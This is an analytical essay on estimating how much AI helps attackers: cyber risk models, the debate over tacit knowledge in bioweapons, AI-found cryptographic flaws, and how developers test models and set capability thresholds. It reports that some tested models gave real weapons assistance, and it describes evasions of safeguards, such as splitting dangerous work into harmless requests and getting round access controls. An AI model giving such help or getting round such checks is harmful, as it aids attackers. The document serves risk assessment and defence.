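Attackers can retry. If a burglar gets three independent tries at the lock, the chance of opening it rises from 0.2 to 0.49, and the chance that the whole attempt succeeds rises to about 0.16. This is more than the burglar gains from AI help that doubles the chance on a single try. Retrying helps much less if the burglar has the wrong tool, because every try will fail for the same reason. It also matters whether a failed try sets off an alarm.

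Multiplying the steps' overall success rates can give the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose half of all burglars are professionals who always find the valuables and always leave unseen, while the other half always fail at both. Each step has a success rate of 0.5, so multiplying the rates gives 0.25, but half of the burglars succeed at both. For the second step, an analyst has to use the chance that burglars leave unseen if they have already found the valuables. Here that chance is 1, and 0.5 × 1 gives the correct 0.5.

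Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind. Multiplying these probabilities is mathematically sound, but they are harder to estimate because an expert has to imagine the criminals who would get past the earlier steps. Those criminals are probably more skilled than the average criminal who tries.

An attacker may also have another route. If a burglar can try both the lock and a window, and the window has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44. Anterola and colleagues point out that acquisition and release in a biological attack might also have alternative routes. If so, a risk model that gives each stage a single small probability would underestimate the danger, and a bottleneck would offer less protection than it appeared to.

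The attacker may have a substitute for AI. If a locksmith would have doubled the burglar's chance of opening the lock, an AI system that offers the same improvement at the same price adds nothing. Hackers can already buy passwords from criminals who specialise in stealing them, so the uplift from an AI system that helps them get into a network is only its improvement over that service, which could include a lower price.

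Finally, AI can increase the number of attackers instead of their success rate. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 beginners to take up burglary, and each makes two attempts a year with a 0.03 chance of success per attempt. The average success rate falls from 0.065 to 0.047 because the beginners are worse than the original burglars, but the expected harm rises from $130,000 to $190,000. A test that measured only the success rate would wrongly suggest that the chatbot reduced harm.

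Murray and colleagues include the number of actors in their calculation but do not model how that number changes with the chance of success. They acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to work. Their risk models also treat each step as either a complete success or a failure, although partial success can still do damage, as when a thief finds only half the valuables.

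### Turning test scores into probabilities

Nobody has records of how often criminals with a particular AI system complete each step of an attack, so the SaferAI researchers started with a baseline in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They took the baseline's numbers from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and had specialists review them.

They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that the review could catch bad numbers, although the test covered only one person and one scenario.

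To estimate what AI would change, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws reported to companies for a reward, and tests whether an AI system can find, exploit or fix them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five from across the range.

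They then asked experts to suppose that a selected task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, and that criminals had full access to that system. The experts estimated how likely criminals would be to complete a particular step, how many would attempt the attack, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would cause. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers as a group and then estimated again.

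For the small-company ransomware scenario, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates in each round. To save work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, because AI could not improve those steps much.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine completed the process. These nine estimated AI's effect on only that one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

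A computer then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's ranges, and calculated the total harm, repeating this many times to produce a range of possible totals. That range reflects how unsure the experts were and how much they disagreed, but the method can't correct a mistake they all made.

The benchmarks are weakest as a guide to real crime when an attack depends on deceiving people, because neither tests whether an AI system can write a convincing fraudulent email. The researchers used the hacking scores as a rough sign of that ability too, and they list this as a limitation.

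### What the nine cyber models found

The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025. The expected yearly loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attack | Attacker's level (1 to 5) | Expected loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Higher |
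| Overloading a service until it fails | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The seven-out-of-nine result can't show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack, because the researchers had excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The largest rise was in phishing, where the benchmarks were least relevant.

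The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with less room for very large losses. That lowered the average even where they saw little change.

The part of the formula that contributed most to the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly raised the chance of success, and in others the number of attackers or the damage from each attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract more police attention.

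In the data theft scenario, as in the burglary example with the beginners, AI did not improve the attackers' chance of success, but it increased the number of attacks enough to raise the expected loss. This counts against a simple version of the claim that the most serious help solves one hard step. In some of the models, AI does more harm by adding attacks than by making each one more effective.

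Other results fit the claim better. AI helped more with initial access, execution and impact than with the other tactics, although the pattern varied by scenario. When explaining their estimates, the simulated experts often said that attackers would become much more dangerous once AI overcame certain narrow obstacles. For sabotage of large infrastructure, they thought the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. These are an AI model's opinions about AI, so they are weak evidence, but they identify a specific step researchers could test.

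The researchers also considered whether AI would let criminals attack bigger and better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones.

These results describe AI systems that are now more than a year old. The best system in the study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected Cybench as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. Murray and colleagues had also estimated much higher losses from a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks than from the AI of 2025. The best systems are now close to that level, at least on hacking puzzles.

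### How wide the uncertainty is

The small-company ransomware scenario is the only one for which both human and simulated experts estimated AI's effect. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each step were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The two groups disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

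Because these differences multiply, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about the other eight scenarios, the estimates for those scenarios could be far too low.

The human estimates were uncertain too. For the human group, the average predicted loss lay above the middle half of the range because a few very large losses pulled it up. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

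Modest errors in individual estimates can multiply into a large error in the total. Suppose an analyst's estimate of the chance of success at each of the five burglary steps is 20% too low. The estimated chance of completing all five is then only a third of the true one. If the analyst's estimates of the number of burglars, the attempts each one makes and the damage per burglary are also half the true values, the expected harm comes out about 24 times too low, even though no single estimate is off by more than a factor of two.

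### What the numbers can and cannot support

A comparison between two kinds of help is often more reliable than the estimate of total harm. If there were really 1,000 burglars instead of 100, the estimated harm would be ten times too low. But doubling the chance of opening the lock would still double the harm, and perfect advice about houses would still add only 11%, because the error cancels out. A government could therefore use the model to choose between better locks and lessons in making a house look occupied, even if it did not trust the dollar figure.

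Murray and colleagues recommend their method for this kind of decision. Defenders can use it to find the steps where a protection would reduce harm most. Researchers can use it to find uncertain estimates that strongly affect the result, then build a test or run an experiment to improve them. In the nine cyber models, though, all four parts of the formula contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them better would still leave the total uncertain.

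Developers can use the same reasoning to place their safeguards. OpenAI says severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it puts barriers throughout the chain so that an attacker who gets past one can still fail at another. Three barriers that each stop half of attackers let one in eight through if they work independently, but half if the same trick defeats all three. The SaferAI models leave out safeguards and assume attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, so a release with working protections should cause less harm than they estimate.

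A ranking of steps can still be wrong if it is based on the wrong scenario. Anterola and colleagues borrowed step probabilities from the SaferAI ransomware scenario to describe a different attack, the takeover of a whole company network. The SaferAI experts had expected AI to help most with initial access and execution. But when Folkerts and colleagues tested AI agents on a simulated network, the agents struggled most with lateral movement and exfiltration. Every agent was given the same initial access, so the test could not show whether that step was harder. A defender who relied on only one of these results might protect the wrong step.

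The estimate of total harm is much less trustworthy. Anterola and colleagues calculated that unrestricted public access to an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could add $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses. They started from an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range alone, their answer would vary from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They also chose the sizes of AI's effects themselves and ignored the help AI gives defenders. They call the calculation illustrative and conclude only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion.

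Murray and colleagues likewise advise against using their exact figures for decisions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* also estimates risk as probability times severity, but offers no universal way to convert a benchmark score into real-world harm.

One advantage of the numbers over words such as "significant" is that events can prove them wrong. One of the SaferAI models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, the researchers will have a reason to revise the model, although AI's effect will be hard to separate from other changes in crime and defence.

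Biology offers almost no feedback of this kind because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm from observed cases, so they used the formula to organise the problem but did not calculate a total. They most lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at acquisition, formulation and release, the stages where they think the need for materials and practical skill still stops most attackers.

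## Why practical help usually matters more than theory, and when it does not

If materials and practical skill stop most attackers, a model that explains the science may add little danger, while one that rescues a failed procedure may add a lot. This is the reasoning behind the claim that the most serious AI failures are operational. It has three premises:

1. The general knowledge behind an attack is already widely available.
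2. Most attempts fail when people try to carry them out.
3. A model can supply some of what those people lack.

If all three are true, a model's failure adds the most danger when the model gives working help at the step where an attempt would otherwise fail, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

People who make this argument often leave its third premise unstated, though experts dispute it most: that the missing skill can be put into words. If it can't, a chatbot can't teach it, and the attacker fails with or without the chatbot.

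### How much is already public

In late 2024, the first premise seemed fairly well supported. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models available at the time did not meaningfully raise the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with having internet access. A US national security commission on biotechnology had reached the same view in January 2024, reasoning that the models offered no new information.

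A newer test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism is less reassuring. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen describes it in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point. Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, and 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. A third of the models gave what Bergen calls "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

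Public information can also be hard to find. A fact in one of ten thousand scientific papers doesn't help a beginner who doesn't know which paper to open. The premise therefore holds best for the textbook science behind biological and chemical weapons, and weakens as the knowledge becomes more specialised or, as with nuclear weapon design, secret.

### Why weapons programmes have failed

The best-known evidence for the second premise is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult released its material in and around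 Tokyo several times, apparently without harming anyone. Some members accidentally breathed it in and did not fall ill.

Bleek relied on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted with cult members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). He thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain and would probably have failed at later stages if it had. The programme's head had studied viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to grow.

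This is good evidence that attempts fail in execution, but weaker evidence that they fail for lack of hands-on skill. Bleek attributes much of the failure to bungling. The cult's leader changed direction on a whim, and his followers produced tonnes of material without establishing that it was dangerous. A knowledgeable adviser could have briefly pointed out some of these mistakes. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an AI system could definitely help with some of them today.

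The cult did better with chemistry. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. Richard Danzig, who led the interview study, explained at the launch of its first edition that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If Danzig is right, written instructions help a chemical attacker more than a biological one. Yet a recipe was of limited help to the Islamic State. Although the group at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, Bergen notes that the mustard gas it made was weaker than what armies used in the First World War.

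Bleek counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make biological agents and spread them through the air. One was by a rich cult that lacked the right expertise, and it killed no one. The other was the set of anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that they were the work of one man, a government researcher who specialised in biological weapons and had access to secure laboratories. These outcomes fit the second premise, but two cases can't establish a pattern. The rarity of biological attacks also partly reflects terrorists' choices, since most have never tried one and prefer guns and vehicles, which are reliable and easy to get.

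State programmes had far more money and staff, but they struggled too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists designed at an institute in Russia. They sent samples and extensive written protocols to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't make the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

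Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, also interviewed scientists from the old American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking one Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans told her that their programme took about two decades to learn enough about its agents to use them as weapons.

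Nuclear weapons designers also learn much of their craft on the job. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites mid-1990s research, based on interviews with American weapons scientists, which found that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed designers in that period, argued in 1995 that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, even if the documents survived.

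These timescales probably overstate how long a terrorist group would need. The Soviet and American governments wanted weapons that an army could produce in quantity, store and depend on, whereas a small group might settle for something much cruder.

### What the missing knowledge is like

The Kazakh factory lacked tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready but be unable to explain how. Laboratory scientists sometimes say their cells look "happy", but a newcomer can't learn to see this from hearing it said. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes much laboratory skill as muscle and sense memory learned from mentors.

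Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks practical ability depends on more than individual skill. A team that has worked together for years knows things that no single member does, and it loses that knowledge when it breaks up. An organisation's habits can also help people learn from each other or prevent them from doing so. Secrecy makes learning harder, because people hiding from the police can't freely share their problems and results. After police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

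This account strengthens the second premise but casts doubt on the third. The more an attack depends on skills that nobody can write down, the less a chatbot can help with it. Someone who fully accepted Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view would expect a model's practical advice to fail at the hardest steps, for the same reason the Soviet protocols did.

### The case against the barrier

The most direct challenge is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025), which argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier when it may not be one.

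Part of the argument is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate. They break it down into separate capabilities and argue that a model could describe many of these in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the paper, concludes that tacit knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it. On this view, the barrier shrinks whenever somebody finds a better way to explain a skill.

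Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training. He learned difficult chemistry from the internet, chose between alternatives when the instructions didn't fit his situation, and solved problems as they came up. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than the laboratory procedures scientists use with animal viruses. They also point to past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work.

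Finally, Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they argue that the usual benchmarks don't measure this, or how much a model can help people who are already skilled.

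Other results support this. Moulange cites the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people and models explain why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while the best model of early 2025 scored about 45%. OpenAI has a similar set of questions, some of which are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried a procedure themselves. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% scored by a strong specialist with a PhD, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

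Models may also be able to infer skills that experts have never explained. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a model studies experts' decisions, works out the patterns behind them, and turns those patterns into steps a novice can follow. But the model needs records of what experts did, and few records of secret weapons work are likely to be public.

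### Replies to the critics

In reply to the argument from definitions, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that people can put some tacit knowledge into words. But she says analysts have defined the term narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips, and then shown that AI can supply the tips. That leaves out knowledge held by a team or built up through years of handling one organism.

A written test can only measure knowledge that somebody has managed to write down. When a model beats virologists at diagnosing failed experiments, it has overcome a real obstacle that many people used to call tacit. But the result is weak evidence that the person reading the diagnosis can carry out the repair. Moulange accepts this limit and notes that physical skills are hard to test in writing.

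Her other objection is that AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that a novice may not know enough to notice. An expert could spot more of them but would still have to check the advice in a laboratory. Even perfect instructions need adjusting to local equipment and conditions, which takes judgement.

The Breivik case is also weaker evidence than it first appears. He made explosives, and if Danzig is right about recipes, success in chemistry is poor evidence about biology. His manifesto recommended biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence emerged that he had obtained the means to make one. People study him because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried to learn the same skills and gave up. He also learned them from the internet of 2011, without a chatbot, so AI might add less for a determined amateur like him than for a person who gives up easily.

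Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of the advice in the conversations with the three models but did not have novices follow it. Testing whether accurate advice is enough requires trials with people in real laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides evidence that models help novices complete a wide range of biology tasks, but only tasks done on a computer.

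The critics still have a good point about the historical evidence. The Kazakh factory had documents, which can't answer questions. A visit from people who could look at the problem and suggest what to try got production moving. A chatbot falls somewhere between the documents and the visit. It can respond to a description or a photograph of a failed experiment, but it can't watch someone's hands or notice something they fail to mention. The Soviet case shows that documents weren't enough, but not how much of the visit a chatbot could replace.

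Another objection is that the main barrier for attackers is getting materials and equipment, not skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, replies that automated laboratories and outside contractors may make equipment easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around obstacles to obtaining materials. That seems right, but the first point is about the future and the second is about particular facts, so neither shows that general knowledge is enough now.

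The third premise is therefore partly true. Models can already diagnose many problems that used to require a specialist, but there is little evidence that they can replace practice. Nobody has measured how much of the difficulty in a real weapons project comes from diagnosing problems and how much comes from needing practice.

### Experts who need an idea

The claim that practical help usually matters more than theory fits experts less well, because someone who wants to create a new threat may need a scientific idea more than troubleshooting. After an expert meeting in January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished between the risks of diffusion, which spreads dangerous abilities to more people, and amplification, which makes capable people more dangerous. Practical help for beginners is mainly a diffusion risk.

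AI can already produce new biological designs. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had used an AI program to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. Moulange says AI-designed viruses of this kind, which infect bacteria, have outperformed the best that scientists had found in nature.

Some of the people developers worry about are experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that significant dual-use research has links to hostile states whose users routinely evade the company's access controls, but not as evidence that its models were making an attack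 imminent.

New ideas still have to work, so they are most dangerous in the hands of people who can already build and test things, such as the staff of a state programme. In 2022, scientists at an American drug company showed that an AI model could propose thousands of highly toxic compounds within hours. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that a list of compounds is not a weapon, since nobody knew whether anyone could make the compounds or whether they would be stable. Drug companies start from similar lists and discard nearly everything on them.

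### When the system does the work itself

The argument from tacit knowledge depends on a person having to carry out each step. For work done on a computer, an AI agent, a system that can use tools and act on its own, can carry out the steps instead. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no human hacker had to understand or follow instructions from them.

A criminal with a capable agent might still need money, access to the model and a target, but very little skill. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they were concerned that AI makes sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to get. Some of these companies sell both AI and security products, so they have a commercial interest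 in the warning, but criminals have already used agents to run parts of real cyber operations.

AI agents make practical help more serious because they complete the task themselves, though they don't make theory more important than practice. They also undermine any safeguard that depends on users being too unskilled to follow good advice.

Biology is more resistant because a person or machine has to handle the organisms. Automated "cloud" laboratories, which customers control over the internet, could change that. In an article for Centrum Balticum, Kathleen Vogel notes that people have identified them as a possible future way to make biological weapons remotely. These laboratories would reduce the manual skill a customer needs, but their owners could check who the customers are and what they order.

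### When theory becomes a working attack

In cryptography, turning a theoretical finding into an attack can take very little extra work. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and was then a candidate for an official US standard.

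The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model worked mostly on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking the key, so halving the strength cuts the work by much more than half. For example, guessing a 20-bit key takes up to about a million tries, while a 10-bit key takes up to about a thousand.

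The discovery was pure mathematics, a symmetry in HAWK's structure that no earlier attack had used. Anthropic could also release a program that carries out the attack from start to finish. The Hacker News (2026) gives its expected running time against a smaller version of HAWK as about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. Someone can run the program without understanding the symmetry. Turning the discovery into a working attack meant writing code, whereas the Soviet factory needed years and a visit from the designers to turn a written design into a product.

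Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls the work a substantial research advance that did not affect any system in use. Anthropic could publish the method and the program because nobody was relying on HAWK to protect real data.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, working separately and testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software update can't fix them as it would a coding mistake. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that users can't get help with developing new attacks on widely used cryptography.

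The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography were unaffected. The government's notices on 2 December are hard to reconcile with each other. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Without the methods, outsiders can't tell how much work it would take to turn these weaknesses into a usable attack.

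The companies treated a mathematical method as too dangerous to publish, which is evidence against a simple rule that practical help matters more than theory. A developer that blocked requests for attack code but answered any question about the mathematics could give away the harder part, because a competent programmer or another model might be able to write the code.

### Many harmless answers

Some harms involve no step that a person would fail at without a model's help. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for 500 glowing reviews, each in a different customer's voice. Any one of them reads like an honest opinion, and the owner could have written it in five minutes. The deception comes from the number of reviews, and the chatbot saves the owner about 42 hours of writing. Influence campaigns and some kinds of fraud work much the same way.

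A dangerous technical project can also be split into many requests that each have an ordinary scientific use. This case is closer to the original claim because, unlike any number of the reviews, the answers together may provide practical help at a bottleneck, even though no single answer does.

A safeguard that judges one answer at a time can miss misuse. After its biology cases, Anthropic said intent was hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. It concluded that safeguarding dangerous biological content would require information about the account and the institution behind it, and stored records that investigators could search for misuse.

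### The claim that survives

The claim that practical help matters more than theory is strongest when a person with little expertise attempts something physical, based on mostly public science. Helping that person with a failed step probably adds more danger than giving a general explanation, if instructions alone can fix the problem. Evidence from past weapons programmes supports this fairly well, although most of it predates chatbots and comes from a handful of cases.

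Help is most dangerous where the attacker would otherwise fail, but that is true almost by definition, and it gives developers no reason to expect the dangerous answers to be practical ones. A state laboratory might fail because it lacks an idea, and a fraud gang because it lacks staff. Developers have to work out what a particular attacker lacks before they can tell which answers would matter. For harms that come from sheer volume, they have to look beyond individual answers.

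## Testing what a model can do in a domain

Once a developer knows what a particular attacker lacks, it has to find out whether its model can provide that. Developers do this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it refuses as little as possible. They rely on these evaluations because they can't have the model help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works.

### From a threat model to a score

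OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five bottlenecks to watch for the threat model in which an expert wants to create a new biological threat: coming up with an idea, designing something new, doing the laboratory work, running the operation and automating the laboratory. OpenAI chose them with help from 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists at a two-day workshop.

Testers then need a task that requires the same skill as the dangerous step but produces nothing dangerous. For the design step, one of OpenAI's tasks uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. A company had measured how the protein behaved after each of 411 small changes but had not published the results, so a model could not have memorised them. OpenAI gives the model about half of the measurements and has it predict the rest. Someone who can predict the effect of a change will have fewer failed experiments when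 designing either a medicine or a weapon.

The testers also decide what score would worry them, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold. For SHP2 it chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI based the threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the approach preliminary.

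Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which testers call "helpful-only" or "railfree". Without such a version, a low score might only mean that the model declined to answer. But removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. On SHP2, a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35, lower than the version with refusals, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

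Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A valid high score shows that the model has the ability, but a model that scores low may still have an ability the testers didn't find. Attackers may find it after the test by writing better prompts or building better tools, and they can keep trying for months.

### Automated tests and deeper investigations

OpenAI runs automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, on every model that its framework covers. They are quick enough to repeat with each release, and each has an indicative threshold. Its Deep Dives are slower investigations that check whether the automated results mean what they seem to mean. They might involve experts probing the model by hand, an outside organisation assessing it, or people using it in a real laboratory.

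After a model crosses an indicative threshold, staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold or ask for a Deep Dive. The group also considers how reliable the tests are. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the agent, released in 2025, as High in biology as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that threshold.

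### What the thresholds mean

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing kind of attack significantly more likely or more damaging, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could make possible a kind of attack with no real precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well as before release. OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

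Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of the background a CB-1 attacker might have. Anthropic defines CB-2 by whether the model can substitute for rare experts, because the company thinks a shortage of such experts limits the development of new weapons.

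| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
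| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from one broad instruction |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |

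CB-1 is similar to OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but the higher thresholds, CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical, differ more. As worded, Critical concerns what an expert could achieve with the model, while CB-2 concerns whether a team could succeed without such an expert. A model that helped one brilliant virologist finish a project might reach Critical but not CB-2, so one company's finding that a model hasn't crossed its threshold doesn't show that the model is below the other company's.

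### Biology tests, from recall to laboratory work

The easiest biology tests to run are also the least like laboratory work. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) separates tests of what a model knows from tests of whether it can do useful research tasks. WMDP, a 2024 set of expert-written questions about dangerous knowledge, tests what a model knows. Researchers widely used its scores as a sign of how much a model could help an attacker.

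A multiple-choice test doesn't distinguish recognising an answer from being able to produce it, and a model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter right. The WMDP benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because current models beat specialists on much harder questions.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work because it asks about failed experiments. Experts score about 22% on it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. The model scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to answer with shortcuts, which makes it less likely that the model was exploiting clues in the questions.

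VCT still separates this year's models from those of early 2025, when the best score was about 45%, but it is much worse at separating the newest models from each other. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards ranged from about 59% to 62%.

Comparing models with human experts is no longer very useful for ranking the models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model, which OpenAI released in the summer, outscored every human specialist on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

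OpenAI's own troubleshooting test uses procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used, then invented three realistic mistakes for each, which gave 156 questions. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals.

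OpenAI says this test may be approaching saturation, the point at which scores no longer distinguish between models, and is considering retiring it. The test could be near saturation even though the model still gets about half the questions wrong, perhaps because some of the remaining questions have no clear answer. Once models are well above the threshold, a few more points are unlikely to change the decision about High anyway.

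#### Agents that have to produce something

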